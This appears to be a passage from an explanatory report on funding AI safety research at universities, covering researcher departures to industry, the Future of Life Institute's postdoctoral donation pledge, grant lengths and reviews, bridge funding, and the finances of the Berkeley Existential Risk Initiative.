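All four former postdocs became professors, while four of the five former PhD students left universities. If short postdoc contracts were the main reason people left, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But ten people are far too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample, since labs have good reason to list former members who did well and may leave out those who gave up research.

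The counts also don't show why anyone left. The three graduates who joined companies may have turned down offers of secure academic jobs, or may never have received any.

Researchers can also keep a university post while working elsewhere. Andrew Critch is a part-time research scientist at the Berkeley centre and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs have provided a growing share of academic AI researchers' income since about 2017. For someone on soft money, an outside job may make a short university contract easier to accept, though the group gets less of their time.

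### The Future of Life Institute's pledge

The Future of Life Institute has tried to discourage its postdocs from joining AI companies. Its Vitalik Buterin postdoctoral fellowship pays $80,000 a year for up to three years. Applicants can be based anywhere, but their mentor must promise in writing to support them, according to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*. The published terms don't mention renewal. By contrast, the institute's PhD fellowship lasts five years and can be extended, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*.

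The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellows must agree that if they join certain companies within two years of finishing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options. The fellow and the institute choose the charity together. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, and the pledge applies even to jobs on their safety teams.

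The institute gives two reasons for the pledge: it wants a community of safety researchers without financial conflicts of interest, and it considers a move to one of these companies "a net negative for humanity". A fellow who hopes to work at OpenAI next year might hesitate to publish research that embarrasses the company, and the pledge makes that job less valuable.

A former fellow with a $300,000 company salary would donate $150,000 and keep $150,000 before tax, still nearly twice the fellowship stipend. The fellow would end up with less than before only if the company paid less than $160,000. The wording sets no end date for the donations, so it is unclear whether they would stop after two years or continue as long as the person stayed at the company.

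The main objection is that the pledge penalises people whose academic contracts end. The pledge treats a fellow who turns down a professorship to join Google DeepMind the same as one who joins after applying for 30 academic jobs and getting none. The two years after a fellowship are when a researcher is most likely to need a new employer. Suppose a fellow finishes in August 2028 and takes a one-year postdoc. If the grant behind it isn't renewed, she will be looking for work in August 2029, with a year of the pledge still to run.

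In the institute's defence, fellows know the terms before they accept, and they can work for universities, governments, nonprofits and many other companies without donating anything. An exemption for people who couldn't find another job would be fairer but hard to enforce, since a fellow who wanted to join a company could apply for few other jobs.

The fellowship may also help people stay in universities. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, by a researcher who helped review applications for its PhD fellowships, argues that the Buterin fellowships provide a clearer academic route into AI safety. There is too little evidence to tell whether the pledge itself keeps anyone in a university. The institute lists only four past postdoctoral fellows, and people who already planned to join a company probably didn't apply.

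### Do departures help AI safety?

A departure that hurts a university group may still help the field. Companies decide how to train and release the most advanced models, so a researcher who learned to detect deception in small models at King's College London might prevent more harm by testing a company's next model before release. On this view, universities should expect to train people for companies, much as medical schools train doctors for hospitals.

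This argument is strongest for work that only companies can do, and weaker when a researcher would have done the same work in either place, because less of it becomes public after a move to a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who left universities published about 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top companies reduce the number of papers published each year by about 1,000 in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

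Safety research can be useful without being published, since a company researcher may fix a dangerous model without writing about it. But other companies can't copy the fix if they don't know about it. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel after they moved to industry. Less novelty would harm work on new theories of alignment more than routine safety testing.

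An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* pointed out that much of the evidence on how robust AI models are comes from the companies that sell them. If most experts work for those companies, governments and journalists will have fewer independent experts to consult.

The group also loses a supervisor. Suppose a research scientist who guides two PhD students leaves halfway through a three-year project, and the group needs six months to replace her. The students lose a combined year of day-to-day supervision, and the replacement has to learn unfamiliar code. If only the departed scientist understood the experiment, the group may drop it.

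A researcher who moves to a company can sometimes keep advising former students, but she may not be free to discuss the unreleased models she now works on. Her old group also has fewer people to train new postdocs, so a company that hires too many of a university's supervisors may eventually have fewer good safety researchers to recruit.

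## How long should grants be, and what else would make jobs steadier?

Grants that pay salaries should probably last three to five years, with a review partway through, while grants for computing or a single experiment can be much shorter. No study seems to have compared grants of different lengths in AI safety, so this is a judgement about costs and risks. Earlier funding decisions, notice periods and financial reserves would also make jobs steadier, and some of these measures cost very little.

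### The case for short grants

AI changes so quickly that a funder can't know in 2027 which research it will want in 2030. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) noted that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Some prominent forecasts are now much shorter. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "minimal AGI" he means an AI agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI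 Within Three Years* (2026).

If they are right, a five-year grant that starts in January 2027 will mostly pay for work the group planned before such systems existed. By 2029, AI might do much of the coding and many of the proofs the group hired people for. A foundation that had kept its money could then spend it on whatever was still scarce, such as computing time or people who can check the AI's work.

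Short grants also leave more of a budget free each year. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on ten groups of equal size. If the grants last five years and their end dates are evenly spread, two end each year and the foundation has $2 million to spend on something new. With two-year grants, five end each year, so it has $5 million to spend and a new professor can compete for five grants a year instead of two.

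With one-year grants, the foundation can also stop paying for weak work sooner. Nobody can reliably tell from a proposal whether a group will do well, but after a year the foundation can look at what the group did before paying for more.

### Can a series of short grants replace a long one?

José Luis Ricón argues in Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* (2021) that several short grants with a review between them can do what one long grant does. Donald Braben, who ran a funding scheme called Venture Research, uses the physicist Max Planck as an example of a scientist who needed 20 years. Planck finished his doctorate in 1879 and published his revolutionary work on energy in 1900. Ricón answers that Planck published throughout those years and didn't spend them all on one problem. Planck could have explained at any point what he was working on, so a modern panel could have funded him in stages.

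Ricón couldn't think of any long project whose progress reviewers couldn't have assessed along the way. The Human Genome Project took over a decade but produced results throughout. Even a mathematician who has no proof after a year can show failed attempts, and other mathematicians can judge whether they were sensible. Ricón criticizes Manso's model for leaving out such interim evidence.

Ricón accepts that funding a project in stages can go wrong. Suppose a biologist needs five years to build a cheaper tool for measuring DNA, and another five to use it for a much better test of ageing. The tool alone won't impress anybody, so if the biologist might not win the second grant, they have reason to choose a safer five-year project. Ricón suggests that a funder should approve the whole plan at the start and guarantee the second grant if the tool works.

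For an AI safety group, the guarantee would matter most. Ricón concedes that most scientists apply to different reviewers each time, who don't know the whole plan, and that this favours longer gaps between reviews. The Alignment Project's winners may not even have a second round to enter. Ricón is also writing about research rather than jobs. Five consecutive one-year grants may pay for the same research as one five-year grant, but a postdoc would reach the end of a contract five times.

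### What flexibility costs

Suppose a foundation funds three groups for three years each, and one group proves weak. With one-year grants, the foundation could drop the weak group after the first year and free two of the nine group-years of funding, or 22%.

But if staff spend two months of every year reapplying for grants and looking for other jobs, they lose 17% of their time, in the good groups as well as the weak one. The two months are an assumption. A PI may do most of the grant writing, while a nervous postdoc might spend more than two months on job applications.

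Staff on a three-year grant also have to look for jobs, but only in the third year, so each group loses two months instead of six. Replacing the weak group also takes time, because the new one needs about six months to hire. The table below takes all this into account and shows how many months of good work the foundation gets from three groups over three years, out of a possible 108. It assumes the replacement group is good. In the last row, each group spends two weeks preparing for the review.

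| Type of grant | If the weak group produces nothing | If it is half as productive as the others |
|---|---|---|
| One year, renewed annually | 74 | 79 |
| Three years, no review | 68 | 85 |
| Three years, with a review after year one | 83 | 89 |

One-year grants do better than unreviewed three-year grants only if the weak group is less than a quarter as productive as the others. Adding a review to the three-year grants gives the best result in both columns, because the foundation can still drop the weak group and people in the good groups don't have to look for work every year.

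But the review would be worth holding only if it picked the right group about two-thirds of the time. If the foundation dropped a good group by mistake and kept a half-productive one, it would get about 78 months of good work, fewer than with no review. Choosing correctly is hard after only a year, when a postdoc who arrived in month six has had six months to work. Counting papers wouldn't help much, since the Howard Hughes scientists took years to pull ahead.

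### Long projects and short forecasts

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon don't rule out long projects. Legg's estimate leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI won't arrive before 2028. According to The Decoder, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and says it could match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034. A five-year project that starts in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2031, when its results might be needed most.

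A project that takes five years also has to start five years before anyone needs the answer, and extra money later may not make up for a late start. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to become useful, but gave two reasons to fund it anyway. First, AI might take a long time to become dangerously superhuman, or society might decide to slow it down. Second, if AI keeps improving quickly, AI assistants could take over the research, and groundwork done now would help people use them safely.

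Even so, the funder behind the call expected single projects to last no more than two years. It also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, while its priority topics included ways to make current models misbehave. Applicants with a long theoretical project therefore had to present its first stage as a separate project.

A funder that takes Legg's forecast seriously could still back some long work. Suppose a five-year project would be useless if AGI arrived before 2028, but otherwise worth three times as much as a set of short projects at the same cost. With a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, the long project would be worth 1.05 times as much on average. These numbers are invented, and the short projects would be worth more if the multiple were two, so a mixture is probably sensible. If the foundation with $10 million a year put $4 million into five-year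 grants and $6 million into two-year ones, it would still have $3.8 million free each year.

### Longer grants with a midterm review

Under one arrangement, the funder commits to the full term, reviews the work partway through, and keeps paying unless the review finds a serious problem. For a five-year project, Ricón suggests a review after two and a half years. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, doesn't promise the later years of its large awards.

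The National Institutes of Health's MERIT awards are similar. They support selected scientists for up to ten years in two parts, and scientists can get the second part without competing against new applicants. Ricón contrasts the American defence research agency DARPA, which sets specific milestones and may cut a project after a year, with the Howard Hughes institute, which waits seven years and then looks at a scientist's work as a whole. A review in alignment theory would need to be closer to the Howard Hughes kind, with reviewers willing to read about definitions that didn't work.

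The main drawback of longer grants is less flexibility. Researchers also don't always put length first. Ricón describes a survey in which the NSF's grant holders wanted awards of five years on average instead of the usual three, and 96% thought the increase should help them pursue riskier ideas. But when they had to choose between larger, longer or more awards, 40% chose larger ones and only 24% chose longer ones. The 96% is also weak evidence about what grant holders would do, because they were saying what they would like.

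One NSF grant holder wanted just one more year of funding, because students couldn't finish a project in three years and renewals often came too late to pay their stipends. A modest extension that covers a whole doctorate or postdoc may improve job security more than a very long grant would.

### Earlier decisions

A funder can also make jobs steadier without lengthening the grant, by deciding on renewal a year before it ends. On a three-year grant that ends in August 2029, the PI would hear by August 2028. If the grant is renewed, the university can extend contracts before anybody starts looking for work. If not, the staff find out just before most academic applications are due that autumn.

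If the funder decides early, it judges the group on less evidence. If the decision takes four months, as Coefficient Giving's does, the PI would apply in month 20, when a postdoc who arrived in month six would have worked for 14 months. If it takes six and a half months, the NSF's average, the postdoc would have worked for less than a year when the PI applied. On a two-year grant, the PI would have to apply in month eight, two months after the postdoc arrived. Early decisions therefore make sense only for grants of about three years or more.

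Staff benefit when the funder promises to answer an application by a set date. Applying early isn't enough, since many of NIH's main grants are renewed late even though PIs apply well ahead.

### Final grants that give notice

A final grant pays for a group to wind down after its funder decides not to renew. The Howard Hughes institute did this with two years of reduced support. A foundation could do it with less by paying six months of salaries without setting new research goals.

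Suppose a foundation has three-year grants to ten groups like the one in the earlier payroll example, each paying $330,000 a year in salaries. If it turns down three renewals and gives those groups final grants to cover salaries for six months' notice, those grants cost $495,000, or 5% of what it spent on salaries over the three years. A midterm review may lower that cost. A replacement group needs about six months to hire, so the foundation can pay the old staff while the new group has few salaries to cover.

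Nobody seems to have tested how much this helps. It wouldn't save the group, and the best people might leave as soon as they heard. But a foreign researcher whose visa depends on the job would have eight months instead of two to find another sponsor.

### Several funders with different end dates

Having two grants helps a PI a great deal more if they end at different times. With end dates 18 months apart, a PI who loses one grant has a year and a half to replace it before the other comes up for renewal. If she makes four applications in that time and each has a 20% chance, she has a 59% chance of winning at least one. Meanwhile, she may be able to move people onto the remaining grant.

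The main drawback is the time it takes the PI, since two grants need two applications and two sets of reports. Funders could help by letting PIs choose when their grants end. Finding a second funder of any size is a harder problem in AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, is one possible source of funding. Tallinn expected to give away about $35 million through its 2025 round, in which twelve advisers assessed the applications. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the advisers would have recommended with more money, so that other donors could fill the gaps. With another $5 million, Cornell would have received an extra $60,000, and two labs at Toronto and Michigan would have shared $30,000. Sums like these could cover a few months between grants but wouldn't support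 a team.

Companies have also put money into university safety research. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The new recipients include the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. But the fund's first manager announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so relying on a new funder can also be uncertain. Groups that study how AI companies behave may also not want those companies' money.

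### Bridge funds and no-cost extensions

University bridge funds, like the ones at Bournemouth and Vanderbilt, work like insurance. Suppose a university has 30 groups, each with the same $330,000 a year in grant-funded salaries, and ten of their grants come up for renewal each year. If two renewals arrive three months late, paying those two groups in the meantime costs $165,000, or 1.7% of all 30 groups' annual grant-funded salaries. The university may get some of this back if the funder lets the new grant cover earlier costs.

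Bridge funding costs much more when a renewal fails, so universities usually limit it to a few months. They also need to promise the money early, because staff may leave before a PI applies for help. To protect AI safety staff, a university would have to cover delays by foundations as well as federal agencies.

No-cost extensions are cheaper because the group uses money it already has. A PI who expects a gap can save for it. If the group in the payroll example saved 5% of its two-year salary budget, it would have $33,000 at the end, enough to pay all four grant-funded staff for about five weeks. The PI would have to hire later or manage with less help to save that money, and could use it only if the funder agreed. The Alignment Project's strict end dates would rule this out for many projects, though a funder could allow extensions at no extra cost.

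### Permanent research scientists

Permanent jobs give research staff the most security. France's national computing institute, Inria, employs many of its researchers as permanent civil servants, often in teams it shares with universities. They still apply for grants to pay for students, postdocs and equipment, but they don't lose their salaries when an application fails.

This is expensive to copy with donations. A research scientist on $140,000 costs about $182,000 a year if benefits add 30%. A university that invests a gift and spends 4% of it each year needs about $4.6 million to fund that post. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI more than $11 million. Invested this way, the grant would have paid for two such scientists permanently, with some money left over, instead of a much larger group for five years.

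In a cheaper version, the university would guarantee a year's salary if the scientist's grant isn't renewed. With three-year grants and a 70% chance of renewal, it would pay $182,000 each time a grant ended without renewal, or on average $18,200 a year, a tenth of the post's annual cost. The scientist would then have a year to find another grant or another job.

Permanent jobs also make hiring mistakes harder to correct. Groups can still use a two-year contract first to see whether somebody suits the work, as the Future of Humanity Institute did, and then offer a permanent one. Since American professors published fewer highly cited papers after tenure, a university might want to keep regular reviews. A scientist hired permanently in 2027 would also have to learn to do something else if AI had the skills they were hired for by 2030.

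### Nonprofits that employ staff for universities

Some groups use an outside charity to hire people the university can't hire quickly, or at all. The best-known is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch founded in 2017. It gives university groups free help that they would struggle to get through normal channels, such as buying equipment and hiring experts to support research.

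BERI's early work was mostly routine support. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI organised its first conference at short notice, university staff weren't available outside working hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the centre a web developer, who took over the website from a student. BERI (2017) planned to add machine learning engineers, because writing useful software may help someone who wants to work in industry but does little for the career of a young academic, who needs papers.

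BERI could hire people after a two-month trial, which is much harder at a large university. It also needed money in advance. BERI wrote in its proposal that such an organisation was difficult to run unless it could guarantee contractors at least a year's work, and it wanted to promise its own core staff one or two years of pay. It had about $50,000 at the time. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant of $403,890 in July 2017, the same amount as BERI's 18-month budget for its core staff and its work with the centre.

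Later grants weren't much longer. The table gives some of those that Open Philanthropy made to BERI.

| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff and contractors for the Berkeley centre, 2017 | $403,890 | 18 months, in BERI's budget |
| Further work with the centre, 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years, but 1 year for machine learning researchers |
| Stipends, software and computing for the centre's interns | $500,000 | 2 years |
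| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | $30,000 | 3 years |

At $10,000 a year, the MIT grant is too small to employ anybody and is more useful for paying bills that the university would process slowly. Open Philanthropy has used BERI in the same way alongside larger university grants. In addition to the $775,000 gift to Berkeley for Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab, it gave the lab $59,400 through BERI, about 7% of the total. A $713,000 grant to BERI for research on AI standards and risk management also came with a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

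### Who pays BERI?

By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, two-thirds of it from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation manages charitable accounts for other people, so the filings don't show whether the money came from one donor or several.

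The accounts below are from Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which compiles BERI's tax filings.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.0 million | $2.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 2021 | $2.8 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 2022 | $6.9 million | $3.4 million | $5.8 million |
| 2023 | $7.3 million | $7.0 million | $6.1 million |
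| 2024 | $5.8 million | $7.6 million | $4.3 million |

BERI has used savings to get through lean years before. It raised $8.3 million in 2017, its first year, and spent less than $700,000. Over the next three years it spent $5.7 million more than it received. A university group could rarely save like this, because it has to spend most grants on a particular project by a particular date.

BERI's income may have fallen in 2024 because it no longer handled the money for MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, rather than because donors had lost interest. MATS's *Financial Transparency* says this arrangement applied before 2024, and MATS now raises its own funds. BERI's spending still rose by 9% that year. If it had kept spending $1.8 million a year more than it received, its net assets would have run out in spring 2027.

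BERI was still operating in April 2026, when it described itself as a small, fully remote team that had supported more than 150 groups and projects and spent over $33 million on its programmes since 2017. Donors have continued to support particular projects. For example, Jaan Tallinn gave $141,000 in 2025 for BERI's work with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, according to Longterm Wiki.

### Are jobs at a nonprofit steadier?

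BERI's staff still depend on soft money. Under the 2019 grant, its machine learning researchers' jobs were less secure than the Berkeley centre's own budget. The pay can be good, though. Two of the 30 people BERI employed in 2023, both full-time machine learning engineers, had base pay of about $171,000 and $141,000. In 2026 the Berkeley centre advertised a research scientist job paying at most $156,000.

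In principle, a nonprofit that works with many universities could offer steadier jobs than any one of them. BERI was working with 37 university groups (BERI, 2024), so if one group's grant ended, an engineer could move to another. Suppose a nonprofit employs ten engineers at $200,000 a year each, including benefits, and three of them lose their funding in a year. If each needs three months to find a new group, the nonprofit has to pay them a total of $150,000 while they look, or 7.5% of its annual spending on engineers. Ten separate groups would each have to save $50,000 to offer the same protection.

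Donors usually give money for a particular project, so BERI couldn't simply use money meant for one lab to keep another lab's engineer. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted 89% of BERI's net assets. The other $697,155 would have covered about five weeks of its total spending, or four months of salaries and benefits. BERI also returned $389,745 in grant funds that year.

A donor who wanted to make these jobs steadier could give BERI or a similar charity a reserve to spend on any engineer who is between projects. In the example above, a reserve of $150,000, which is less than it costs to employ one engineer for a year, would protect ten people for a year.
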